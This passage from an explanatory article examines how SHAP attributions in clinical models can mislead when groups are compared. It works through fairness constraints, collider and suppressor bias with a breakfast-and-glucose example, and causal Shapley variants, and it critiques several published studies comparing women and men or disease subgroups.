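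Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the accuracy of decisions about women and men. They based their assumptions about human behaviour on studies of another task, so the simulation shows only what could happen.

More recent work measures other properties of explanations. *GESD* (2026) adds small random changes to a person's features and compares how much explanations shift in each group. Because it first averages SHAP and LIME, a gap can't be attributed to SHAP alone. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines texts that language models write from SHAP results. The texts were less faithful mostly for women and young employees, because of their feature values rather than their sex or age. Non-white applicants more often received a statement that the model hadn't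 used protected characteristics, and texts with such statements mentioned fewer of the secondary features (10.7%, compared with 23.6%). A hospital that adds written summaries to its SHAP plots would need to check the summaries separately.

### Fairness constraints and SHAP rankings

If a model makes more errors for one group, developers can retrain it with a constraint that keeps the error rates similar. Anderson and Visweswaran studied how this affects SHAP rankings. They trained four types of model on the UTICalc data, on COMPAS, and on records of 24,468 patients with atrial fibrillation taking anticoagulants, for whom the models predicted major bleeding. The constraint limited the differences between Black and non-Black people in true-positive and false-positive rates. In the UTICalc data, it reduced the larger of the two differences from 0.29–0.54 to 0.03–0.16, depending on the model.

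They then compared each feature ranking before and after retraining, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order stays the same. For the random forest in the UTICalc data, the correlation was 0.96 among Black children and 0.86 among other children. With only seven features, 0.96 means that two adjacent features swapped places, and 0.86 could result from swapping two features that are two ranks apart. The neural network's ranking changed most, with an overall correlation of 0.61. But the retrained network detected only about 1% of infections, down from 53%, so its new ranking describes a model that misses too many infections for clinical use.

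The paper's "significantly different" label is misleading because it means only that the test failed to show any correlation between the old and new rankings, which happens easily with seven features. A correlation of 0.93 in the UTICalc data therefore counts as a significant difference, while 0.76 in the bleeding data, with 210 features, counts as stable. The study also compared each constrained model with a single unconstrained one. Retraining alone can reorder features, so repeated runs without the constraint would be needed to show how much of the change the constraint caused.

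### When to test the model directly

SHAP works best as a check for whether a model uses a feature such as sex directly. If the exact marginal SHAP value for sex is non-zero, the model uses sex, because a feature it ignores always receives zero. A non-zero conditional value doesn't show this, and a zero of either kind doesn't rule out a problem. A simple test is to switch each patient's recorded sex and run the model again, which also shows how much the prediction changes. In the surgery model, this would reverse every recommendation.

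Changing a patient's recorded sex in the model's input can't reveal whether the model uses other features as stand-ins for sex. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict the protected characteristic from the other features well beyond chance in all four datasets, which shows that stand-ins are available but not that a model relies on them. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation added after training can certify that a decision process is fair, partly because asking what would happen if a person belonged to another group requires causal assumptions. That seems right for the causal question, but changing only the recorded characteristic and comparing the predictions can still show whether a model responds to it.

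SHAP cannot show whether a model makes larger errors for one group, because it never uses the patients' actual outcomes. Suppose women and men have the same feature values and the same predicted risk of 20%, but 30% of the women and 20% of the men have a heart attack. Every SHAP plot will be identical for the two groups. Detecting that the model underestimates women's risk requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

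Such a comparison requires choosing a measure. When the outcome is more common in one group, a model generally can't have equal rates of positive predictions, equal error rates and equally reliable positive results across groups at the same time. For screening, where the aim is to avoid missing disease, Anderson and Visweswaran recommend equal error rates, especially equal sensitivity.

Once a direct test has found a gap, Shapley values can help explain it if they divide the gap itself among the features. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) calculate how much each feature contributes to a measure such as the true-positive rate in each group, then subtract one group's contribution from the other's. The differences add up to the gap, and a statistical test shows which are larger than chance would explain. In census data on income, most versions of their method found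 that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women and marital status disadvantaged men.

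## What separates an importance score from a claim about physiology?

Suppose that in a model of stroke risk, blood pressure has a higher mean absolute SHAP value for women than for men. Concluding from this that high blood pressure does more damage to women's arteries requires four inferences, each of which needs support from outside the SHAP plot.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
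|---|---|
| **Attribution:** blood pressure has a higher score in women | A correct calculation with a stated value function, background and scale |
| **Model behaviour:** the predicted risk changes more with blood pressure in women | A direct check of the model, because a feature's spread and the baseline risk also affect scores |
| **Association:** stroke is more closely related to blood pressure among women | A model that fits both groups well, and a list of the other features it holds fixed |
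| **Causal effect:** raising blood pressure raises stroke risk more in women | No unmeasured shared causes, comparable measurements and no distortion from the way patients entered the study |
| **Mechanism:** pressure damages women's arteries more | Evidence about the biological pathway, and no better explanation through treatment or behaviour |

In the stroke model, blood pressure had different scores in the two patient groups but the same coefficient, so the inference from attribution to model behaviour already failed. Researchers can check that inference by querying the model, and can test the associations on new patients. The causal inference is harder to support because the model is trained to predict accurately, regardless of whether a feature causes the outcome, results from it or does neither.

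In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 patients and used a boosting model to predict kidney disease. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. Insulin prescriptions had the strongest attributions, although insulin had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes, which the model did not include, caused both the prescriptions and the kidney disease. Smoking caused kidney disease but ranked last because it acted through high blood pressure, which the model included.

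Carriero and colleagues conclude that SHAP describes patterns in the data used to develop a model but doesn't explain why those patterns exist. Reading every attribution as a causal effect resembles the "Table 2 fallacy" in epidemiology, the mistake of reading every regression coefficient that way. The assumptions needed for a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study.

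### Breakfast and diabetes

A feature can receive a large attribution even if it has no association with the outcome on its own. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where *C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, *Y* is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and *U* is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. We can read the units as mg/dl for glucose and grams for carbohydrate. Diabetes affects 15% of patients. Breakfasts contain 60 g of carbohydrate on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and people with and without diabetes eat the same amounts. Knowing only what a patient ate therefore gives no information about the disease.

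Carbohydrate becomes informative once the doctor knows the glucose. Suppose the reading is 135. If the patient ate 30 g, breakfast accounts for 12 mg/dl and leaves 123, close to the 125 expected of someone with diabetes who hasn't eaten. If the patient ate 90 g, breakfast accounts for 36 and leaves 99, which is closer to the 85 expected without diabetes. The best possible prediction from both measurements is a logistic regression:

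$$\text{log-odds of diabetes} \approx 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C - 43.7$$

The table explains this model's predictions for the two patients with conditional SHAP.

| | Patient who ate 30 g | Patient who ate 90 g |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, nothing known | 15% | 15% |
| Risk, breakfast known | 15% | 15% |
| Risk, glucose known | 37% | 37% |
| Risk, both known | 99.6% | 1.6% |
| **Attribution for breakfast** | **+0.31** | **−0.18** |
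| **Attribution for glucose** | **+0.53** | **+0.04** |

Adding breakfast before glucose does not change the predicted risk. Adding the larger breakfast after glucose lowers the risk from 37% to 1.6%, and averaging over the two orders gives breakfast an attribution of −0.18. Marginal SHAP also gives the larger breakfast a negative attribution. On the log-odds scale, the attribution for *C* grams of carbohydrate is −0.16 × (*C* − 60), or −4.8 for the patient who ate 90 g. Anyone who reads these plots as physiology would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

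Breakfast carbohydrate belongs in the model because predictions would be worse without it. It is a suppressor, a feature that improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Glucose is a collider, a variable affected by two others, in this case diabetes and breakfast carbohydrate. Independent causes of a collider become associated once we know its value, and the resulting distortion is called collider bias.

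The simplest case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) has one feature that equals the outcome plus noise and another that is only that noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the outcome perfectly, so a linear model gives both features weights of equal size, even though the noise alone predicts the outcome no better than chance.

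Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that age can be a suppressor in clinical data. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model needs age to identify unusual readings, and SHAP will assign age some importance. Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation method can support claims about the outcome only if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with that outcome. SHAP doesn't guarantee this with either value function.

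Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. But body mass index also directly raises blood glucose and average blood sugar, and the model uses both measurements. A high body mass index can therefore partly explain high readings without diabetes, so its overall attribution is negative.

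### When one group fasts

Suppose the patients come from two clinics, one where they eat breakfast as in the example and one where everyone fasts. The same logistic regression predicts best at both clinics. With each clinic's own patients as the background, the mean absolute SHAP values on the log-odds scale are as follows.

| | Clinic where patients eat | Clinic where patients fast |
|---|---|---|
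| Carbohydrate | 3.2 | 0 |
| Glucose | 6.2 | 5.2 |

Carbohydrate has no importance at the second clinic because it doesn't vary there. A gram of carbohydrate would still raise glucose by 0.4 mg/dl in patients at either clinic, and diabetes raises it by 40 mg/dl at both. If the first clinic treated women and the second treated men, readers could easily mistake the two plots for evidence of a sex difference in carbohydrate metabolism.

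As in the stroke example, a pooled background doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers from each clinic, the average breakfast contains 30 g of carbohydrate, which raises the fasting group's carbohydrate score from 0 to 4.8.

### Differences that come from care and data collection

Treatment can make a dangerous condition look protective. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model of pneumonia deaths to patient records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death than patients without it. Better care probably explains the difference. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people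 with asthma probably notice breathing problems and seek help sooner. This confounding would be dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home.

The cause of even the well-known link between asthma and lower pneumonia mortality is hard to identify, and admission to intensive care may not fully explain it. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a lower adjusted death rate over 28 days than those without asthma (hazard ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.44–0.97). However, these patients had a different illness from those in the pneumonia data, and an unmeasured factor that doubled the death rate could account for the result.

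Care can also differ between subgroups. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, went from 30 to 40 mg/dl, and then levelled off. This pattern was stronger in men, while women's risk rose continuously between 30 and 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men. A biological difference could also produce different curves, so the curves alone don't show which explanation is right.

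A test order can predict the outcome because it reflects a doctor's concern. For example, doctors often measure lactate when they suspect sepsis. Suppose 10% of male patients look very ill and have a 20% risk of death, while the rest have a 2% risk. Doctors order a lactate test for 60% of the very ill men and 10% of the others. Tested men then have a 9.2% risk of death, compared with 2.8% for untested men, even though the test itself has no effect on survival.

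If doctors recognise severe illness less often in women and test only 30% of very ill women, the risks become 6.5% for tested women and 3.4% for untested women. This gap is about half as large as the gap in men. If a model uses "lactate measured" as a feature, that feature could rank lower for women only because doctors made different decisions about whom to test.

Measurement error can also differ between groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, overestimate it more often in patients with darker skin. In the glucose example, suppose both clinics' patients eat breakfast, but the second clinic's glucose meter is less precise, so its noise has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10. The best model for that clinic has a glucose coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.4, and glucose's mean absolute SHAP value falls from 6.2 to 2.1. Diabetes raises glucose by the same amount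 in both groups, but a noisier reading is weaker evidence of diabetes.

Selection into the cohort can reverse an association. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, older age raised the risk of kidney disease, but SHAP linked older age to lower predicted risk. The model used only hospital patients, and both age and kidney disease made admission more likely. A younger person in hospital was therefore more likely to be there because of kidney disease. The negative association helped predict risk among those patients, but it didn't hold in the general population. If age affected admission only for men, the reversal could appear in men and not in women.

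### Shapley values that use causal knowledge

Several methods add causal assumptions to the calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* changes the value function to treat the known features as if someone had set them in the patient. Setting a feature this way can change the features it affects, but not the features that affect it. Marginal SHAP, by contrast, changes only the model's inputs.

Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) instead give up the symmetry axiom and average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. They fill in features not yet added the same way conditional SHAP does.

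The result depends heavily on the assumed causes. Suppose a model uses blood pressure and ignores body weight, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of an ignored test. For a patient who scores 1 on both, the attributions again add up to 1. The table shows how much of that total goes to weight, calculated with the formulas from *Causal Shapley Values*.

| Assumed relationship | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
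|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight affects blood pressure | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure affects weight | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A shared cause affects both | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The data, the model and the patient are the same in every row. Only outside knowledge can tell the analyst which row applies.

Neither asymmetric nor causal Shapley values require a complete causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Asymmetric values require a partial order, such as "age comes before education". Causal Shapley values also require knowing whether features at the same level are correlated because of a shared cause or because they affect each other. They can then split a feature's credit into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features.

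The main test of causal Shapley values used bicycle rentals. It compared two days, one in October and one in December, with temperatures of about 13°C and similar predicted rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, so they explained the cool autumn day differently from the mild winter day. This seems sensible, but the test had no known correct answer.

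Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric values on a neural network that predicts income from US census data. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. The attribution for sex rose from fairly small to the largest, because sex also received credit for its relationship with features such as occupation and working hours. But asymmetric values can be unstable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature normally receives 0.25. If the analyst adds a causal arrow from the first feature to the second, the first receives 0 and the second 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second.

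Causal Shapley values don't fix the breakfast problem. Martin and Haufe found that they still gave carbohydrate a negative attribution, because the model's output does fall when carbohydrate rises at a given glucose level. Their own method, causal-context or cc-Shapley, measures relevance to the outcome *Y* instead of the model's output. It replaces each contribution in the Shapley formula with

$$E[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)]$$

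Here *do*(*S*) means that someone sets the other features in *S* to their values, while the feature of interest, *X<sub>j</sub>*, is only observed. Once a patient's glucose is set to 135, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so it can't create an association between them. Carbohydrate then gets a score of exactly zero. It still helps the doctor interpret a glucose reading, but that contribution is counted in glucose's score.

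In tests on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features, cc-Shapley removed the distortion where the context feature acted mainly as a collider. An algorithm inferred the causal graph for these systems from the data. On real protein measurements, ordinary Shapley values gave one protein a mixed or negative relevance, although that protein alone had a slightly positive association with the target. The cc-Shapley values stayed positive, but this test also had no independent measure of the right answer.

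The method needs a causal graph that includes the outcome and assumes no hidden shared causes. It also needs two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, which is impractical for large models without an approximation. The values don't generally add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

Even a correct cc-Shapley value isn't a treatment effect. In the breakfast example, glucose receives positive relevance, but lowering it would not remove diabetes, because diabetes affects glucose and not the other way round. A related method, *do*-Shapley, counts only causal contributions to the outcome and gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrate.

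Carriero and colleagues note that a suitable graph is rarely available for clinical models with many features. One option is to repeat the analysis with several plausible graphs. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur describes a study of socioeconomic differences and COVID-19 that used three. Analysts comparing subgroups also have to consider whether the same graph fits both groups, since doctors may order a test for different reasons in women and men.

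### Effect modification

In causal terms, a subgroup claim is a claim of effect modification, which means that a factor's causal effect, measured on a stated scale, differs between groups. For example, a randomised trial might find the following risks of stroke with and without a drug.

| | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 0.50 | 0.44 |
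| Women | 10% | 5% | −5 points | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The drug prevents twice as many strokes per 100 men as per 100 women, so sex modifies its effect on the risk-difference scale. But the drug halves the risk in both sexes, so sex doesn't modify its effect on the risk-ratio scale, and modifies it only a little on the odds-ratio scale. Whenever a drug changes the risk and the groups have different risks without it, the risk difference and the risk ratio can't both be the same across groups.

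The claim that a drug "works differently in women" is therefore incomplete without a scale. The risk difference is usually more useful for deciding whom to treat because it shows how many patients benefit. SHAP scores don't measure effect modification on any scale, because they also reflect the feature's spread.

Effect modification doesn't establish a mechanism either. If everyone takes the same dose, women may have a higher concentration of the drug in their blood because they weigh less on average. Sex would then modify the drug's effect even if a given concentration acted identically in men and women. Randomly assigning the drug does not remove this ambiguity, because a trial can't randomly assign sex.

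### Attributions as hypotheses

Attributions may still help researchers generate hypotheses, which Carriero and colleagues accept as a reason to use them. Haufe and colleagues are more sceptical, because a method that highlights suppressors can't reliably identify features related to the outcome. A hypothesis doesn't have to be reliable, but SHAP differences are only worth following up if they turn out to be real more often than differences picked at random.

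Suppose there are 100 possible sex differences in the effects of risk factors, and five of them are real. If SHAP scores differ noticeably between the sexes for four of the five real differences and 38 of the other 95, then about one in ten of the differences flagged this way is real, compared with one in twenty overall. Most of the flagged differences are still false. If the scores differ for only two of the five real ones and the same 38 others, a flagged difference is no more likely to be real than any other.

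Several checks can improve these odds. The difference should persist when researchers retrain the model and when they use data from another hospital. Ideally, the feature should also be associated with the outcome on its own, which would have ruled out breakfast carbohydrate. This check can miss real effects, because some features matter only in combination with others. Most importantly, the hypothesis should predict something that rival explanations don't.

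Lengerich and colleagues did this for the effects of treatment. In intensive-care data, the risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine and fell sharply for those with severely raised creatinine. If treatment caused the fall, doctors would have treated patients with severely raised creatinine more intensively. Doctors did use continuous renal replacement therapy, which filters the blood when the kidneys fail, more often at high creatinine levels. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the data were observational.

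Attributions are easier to judge when researchers already know the physiology. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on six weeks of data from one person with type 1 diabetes. The networks had similar typical errors when predicting glucose 30 minutes ahead, at 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dl. SHAP showed that the slightly more accurate network associated insulin with rising glucose, probably because people inject it when they eat. The other network, which first processed insulin and meals in a physiologically informed way, correctly associated insulin with falling glucose.

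The researchers then used each network to recommend extra insulin in simulations of five periods after meals. The network that had insulin's effect backwards recommended none. The other raised the typical share of time in the target glucose range from 61% to 81%. SHAP helped Prendin and colleagues reject the faulty network because they already knew that insulin lowers glucose. For a feature with an unknown effect, the same plot could have suggested a false hypothesis, and the network's accuracy would not have revealed the error.

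## What do published comparisons between subgroups support?

Unlike the study of glucose prediction, papers that compare SHAP scores between women and men, or between patients with different chronic diseases, usually have no known physiology to check their results against. How much their results support depends on details such as the number of events, the choice of algorithm and the definition of the outcome. The examples below are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common problems with these details are.

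### Kidney disease and coronary calcification

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 2,418 patients at a Beijing hospital for *Machine Learning Analysis of Sex Differences in Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Risk Factors and Prognosis*. All had moderate or severe calcium deposits in their coronary arteries and were having their first procedure to widen those arteries. Over about three years, 263 patients died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned repeat procedure. The researchers trained four types of model on 70% of the patients, chose a boosting model, and plotted its SHAP scores separately for each sex.

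| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 647 | 1,771 |
| Patients with an event | 71 | 192 |
| Have diabetes | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| Have chronic kidney disease | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| SHAP score, diabetes | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| SHAP score, kidney disease | 0.18 | outside the top three |
| Hazard ratio, diabetes (95% interval) | 1.20 (1.02–1.92) | 1.59 (1.19–2.12) |
| Hazard ratio, kidney disease (95% interval) | 2.65 (1.50–4.69) | 1.53 (1.02–2.60) |

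The paper calls kidney disease the most important of five risk factors in women, but its SHAP score is only 0.01 higher than that of diabetes. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for the scores and doesn't state their units or the background dataset.

A rough calculation shows that a gap of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Suppose the model is additive and the women serve as their own background data. Kidney disease then scores 0.18 because each of the 61 women who have it gets an attribution of about 0.95, while the other women each get −0.10. Another sample of 647 women would include a few more or fewer with kidney disease, so the score has a standard error of about 0.01 even if the model stays the same. Refitting the model adds much more uncertainty. A logistic regression fitted to these women would have a standard error of about 0.07 for the kidney score and 0.13 for the diabetes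 score. Calculated the same way, the difference of 0.06 between men's and women's diabetes scores has a standard error of about 0.15.

Kidney disease is more common in women, so even if it had the same coefficient in both sexes, its SHAP score would be 68% higher in women than in men with a separate background dataset for each sex, and 32% higher with a pooled one. Diabetes is about equally common in both sexes, so prevalence can't explain why it scores higher in men.

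The hazard ratios are better evidence, since they don't grow with prevalence and come with intervals. Kidney disease is associated with more events in both sexes, and a stronger association in women is plausible. Ye and colleagues report that the women's hazard ratio is 1.68 times the men's, with an interval of 1.04 to 2.97. But the separate intervals for women and men imply a much wider range for this ratio, about 0.83 to 3.62, which includes 1, or no difference. For diabetes, even the published interval for the ratio includes 1.

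The model's test AUC of 0.92 is also hard to interpret until someone explains a discrepancy in the other test results. The reported precision, negative predictive value and F1-score can all be true only if about 46% of the test patients had an event, compared with 11% of the cohort. To give the model more events to learn from, the researchers added artificial patients, made by interpolating between real patients who had events, but they state that they did this only in the training data. In a separate group of 127 patients, 14 of whom had events, the AUC was 0.86.

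Ye and colleagues rightly state in their results that SHAP values "do not imply causality". In their discussion, they suggest that women's arteries may stiffen more as they calcify, and that falling oestrogen after the menopause may make this worse. They call these explanations speculative and say that they don't come from the SHAP analysis. Yet they also say that the findings underscore the importance of more targeted kidney care for women, and they name two classes of drugs that might help. Women with kidney disease may well benefit from those drugs, but the study didn't test whether they benefit more than men do.

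### Wall stress in aortic aneurysms

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery that can rupture. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on women, one trained on men and a general model trained on everyone. The features included medical history, the shape of the aneurysm on a scan, and simulated stress in the artery wall. Of the 159 women in the data, 36 had an "unstable" aneurysm, as did 65 of the 378 men.

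Aneurysm curvature had the highest SHAP importance in the women's model, while peak wall stress had the highest in the men's. Three of the top 20 features in the women's model described mechanical stress or tension, compared with six in the men's. The SHAP plots don't show uncertainty intervals, and the paper doesn't describe the background data used to calculate the SHAP values.

Correlation between features might explain this contrast. The models received several percentiles of the same stress as separate features, along with wall tension, which should closely follow wall stress because the simulation assumed the same wall thickness for everyone. One model can spread its use of stress over six such features while another relies on three, even if stress is equally informative in both. The researchers don't report checking these correlations, and they didn't add up the attributions of the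 mechanical features. Different spread probably doesn't explain the contrast, because peak wall stress varied about as much in women as in men.

The definition of the outcome also complicates the comparison between the two models. An aneurysm counted as "unstable" if it ruptured or surgeons repaired it, and 86 of the 101 unstable cases were repairs. Guidelines recommend repair at a diameter of 5.0 cm in women and 5.5 cm in men. The models may therefore differ partly because surgeons apply different thresholds to women and men, regardless of any difference in the artery wall.

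The abstract reports that separate models predicted better, based on the highest AUC from five random splits of the data. For women, the highest AUC was 0.946 with their own model and 0.838 with the general one. The results are more modest when averaged over all five splits.

| Average over five splits | Own model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Women, AUC | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Women, accuracy | 82% | 86% |
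| Men, AUC | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Men, accuracy | 73% | 72% |

The women-specific model was less accurate for women than the general model. Each test of it used about 31 women, roughly seven of them with unstable aneurysms, so a single AUC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.09. The reference point is also unstable, because the general model's average AUC for women is 0.80 in this comparison but 0.67 when the paper compares it with a model trained on equal numbers of women and men.

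In that second comparison, the model trained on equal numbers of women and men reached an average AUC of 0.78 for women. If this result holds up, part of the general model's weakness comes from having too few women in its training data. That could be true even if aneurysms behave the same way in women and men.

Kerr and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and carefully describe the SHAP result as a difference in how important mechanical features are to the models. The study shows this difference for the models they trained. A benefit from separate models is plausible, but whether wall stress plays a smaller part in women's ruptures remains untested, since only five women had a rupture.

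### Social factors and a calculated outcome

Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable SHAP-XGBoost models for identifying important social factors*, studied which social factors are associated with a high risk of heart attack and stroke in 4,368 Korean adults aged 40 to 64. They used 52 variables covering friendships, marriage, income, education and health, and trained separate boosting models for the 1,369 men and 2,999 women.

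| Rank | Men | Score | Women | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Years they had known their contacts | 0.31 | Diagnosed medical history | 0.47 |
| 2 | Spouse's education | 0.22 | Income | 0.21 |
| 3 | Diagnosed medical history | 0.18 | Education | 0.19 |
| 4 | Snoring | 0.14 | Years they had known their contacts | 0.17 |

The models predict whether a participant's calculated ten-year cardiovascular risk is at least 5%. This risk comes from the pooled cohort equations, a set of US formulas that differ by sex and use age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes. By this definition, 952 men (70%) and 221 women (7%) were at risk. The analysis did not include participants' actual heart attacks or strokes.

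Merck Manuals' *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment (10-year, ACC/AHA 2013)* lists a coefficient of 12.344 for the logarithm of age in the formula for white men. Skyscape's *10-year Risk for Hard ASCVD (ACC/AHA 2013)* lists −29.799 for white women, plus a coefficient of 4.884 for the square of the logarithm. Age also interacts with cholesterol in both formulas, so these coefficients mean little on their own. The difference is easier to see in the age at which a person's 10-year risk reaches 5%. The next table gives that age for someone with a total cholesterol of 213 mg/dl, an HDL cholesterol of 50 mg/dl and an untreated systolic pressure of 120 mm Hg.

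| | Age at which a man reaches 5% | Age at which a woman reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither smokes nor has diabetes | 54 | 64 |
| Has diabetes | 47 | 58 |
| Smokes | 44 | 55 |

A man with these test results enters the at-risk group in the middle of the study's age range, while a woman with the same results enters it only at the top of the range, unless she also smokes or has diabetes. *2013 ACC/AHA Cardiovascular Risk Guideline* (Goff, 2013) similarly notes that most women have low predicted ten-year risks despite significant risk factors.

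The formulas could therefore produce much of the contrast between the two rankings. Choi and colleagues left age out of their models because it is part of the risk calculation, so any feature that rises with age can stand in for it. The number of years people have known their friends is a likely stand-in, and it ranks first in men, whose risk label depends heavily on age. A diagnosed medical history probably overlaps with diabetes and blood-pressure treatment, which more often decide the label for women. The rankings could differ even if friendship and illness affected the arteries of both sexes identically.

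This calculation shows what effect the formulas could have, but not how much of the difference they caused. To find out, the researchers could score everyone with the same formula and retrain the models, then repeat the analysis with age as a feature. The models also predicted poorly, with AUCs of 0.65 for men and 0.60 for women, so their feature rankings describe weak patterns.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that long friendships may reflect older age, that the study can't establish causal directions, and that differences in baseline risk limit direct comparisons between the sexes. But they also call snoring "an important modifiable risk factor" in men and suggest that drugs or lifestyle changes may help. Other research may support treating snoring, but a model of calculated risk scores provides almost no further evidence for it. The study shows that some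 social factors are weakly associated with the scores. Some of these factors may plausibly also predict heart disease, but testing that would require follow-up of real events.

### A different algorithm in each subgroup

In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided patients in the MIMIC-IV hospital database into 27 subgroups by chronic condition, such as dementia, depression or alcohol abuse. In each subgroup, they tried eight algorithms for distinguishing patients diagnosed with sepsis from those without a diagnosis. They then computed SHAP values for the best algorithm in ten of the subgroups. The models often relied heavily on age, magnesium and variation in red blood cell size.

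The SHAP plots explain ten selected models built with three different boosting algorithms: four with XGBoost, three with CatBoost and three with LightGBM. Some were selected by very small margins. For alcohol abuse, the F1-score averaged over the two classes was 0.7889 for LightGBM and 0.7884 for XGBoost. If magnesium ranks higher in one subgroup than in another, the reason could be the patients, the algorithm or chance. The paper reports no intervals that would help separate these explanations, and it shows the SHAP values only in plots.

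Group sizes varied widely too. The test data included 489 sepsis cases among patients with depression but only 43 among those with autoimmune conditions. Patients could also belong to several subgroups, so the subgroups aren't independent.

A more serious problem is that the available code didn't exclude measurements taken after the sepsis admission, so some of the "predictors" may be consequences of sepsis or its treatment. This could affect subgroups differently if, for example, doctors order different tests for patients with dementia.

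The results also appear to contain errors. The list of the ten best-performing subgroups leaves out chronic blood loss and AIDS, which scored higher than some of the subgroups included. For one type of neural network, all the performance figures for dementia and depression are identical to four decimal places, although the two test sets had 1,374 and 7,976 patients.

Wu and colleagues are unusually candid about what they couldn't verify, including how the boosting models were tuned. They also say consistently, from the methods to the conclusion, that SHAP describes how the fitted models used the variables and does not demonstrate causes or mechanisms. The paper shows that the selected models emphasised different measurements. Chronic disease could plausibly change which measurements indicate sepsis, but testing this would require at least the same algorithm in every subgroup and measurements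 taken before sepsis began.

Choosing a separate algorithm for each group also causes problems in comparisons that don't use SHAP. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026) selected a boosting model for 182 men and a logistic regression for 264 women. They measured importance by how much each feature improved the tree splits in the men's model and by coefficient size in the women's. The rankings "differed substantially between sexes", but they would probably have differed even if both methods had been applied to the same patients.

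Algorithms can disagree about the top predictors even in a large cohort. *High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure* used data on more than 400,000 people in the UK Biobank. The models' top-15 lists together contained 34 different predictors for men and 41 for women, whereas full agreement would have given 15 for each sex. The paper reports 13 predictors found only in men and 20 found only in women, but with so much disagreement within each sex, some of these would be expected even if the sexes didn't differ. Many of the predictors were also strongly correlated, such as creatinine and cystatin C, which both measure kidney function.

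Rankings don't always differ between the sexes. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Biological Age Prediction Model Using Comprehensive Health Checkup Data*, the features with the highest SHAP values were similar in women and men. Such results may be less likely to become a paper's main message, which is one reason a few striking examples can't show how common real differences are.

### Causal arrows from SHAP differences

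Sriram, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDiff-SHAP*, go further than the other studies and use SHAP to look for causal relationships that differ between groups. Their method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of variables whose association, with the other variables held fixed, differs between the groups.
2. For each pair, train a neural network in each group to predict one variable from the other, sometimes with further variables included. Keep the pair if the mean absolute SHAP values differ between the groups.
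3. Give each remaining pair a causal direction, by checking whether the part of a variable that the network can't predict varies equally in both groups.

The second step uses the statistic

$$T=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2/n_1+\sigma_2^2/n_2}$$

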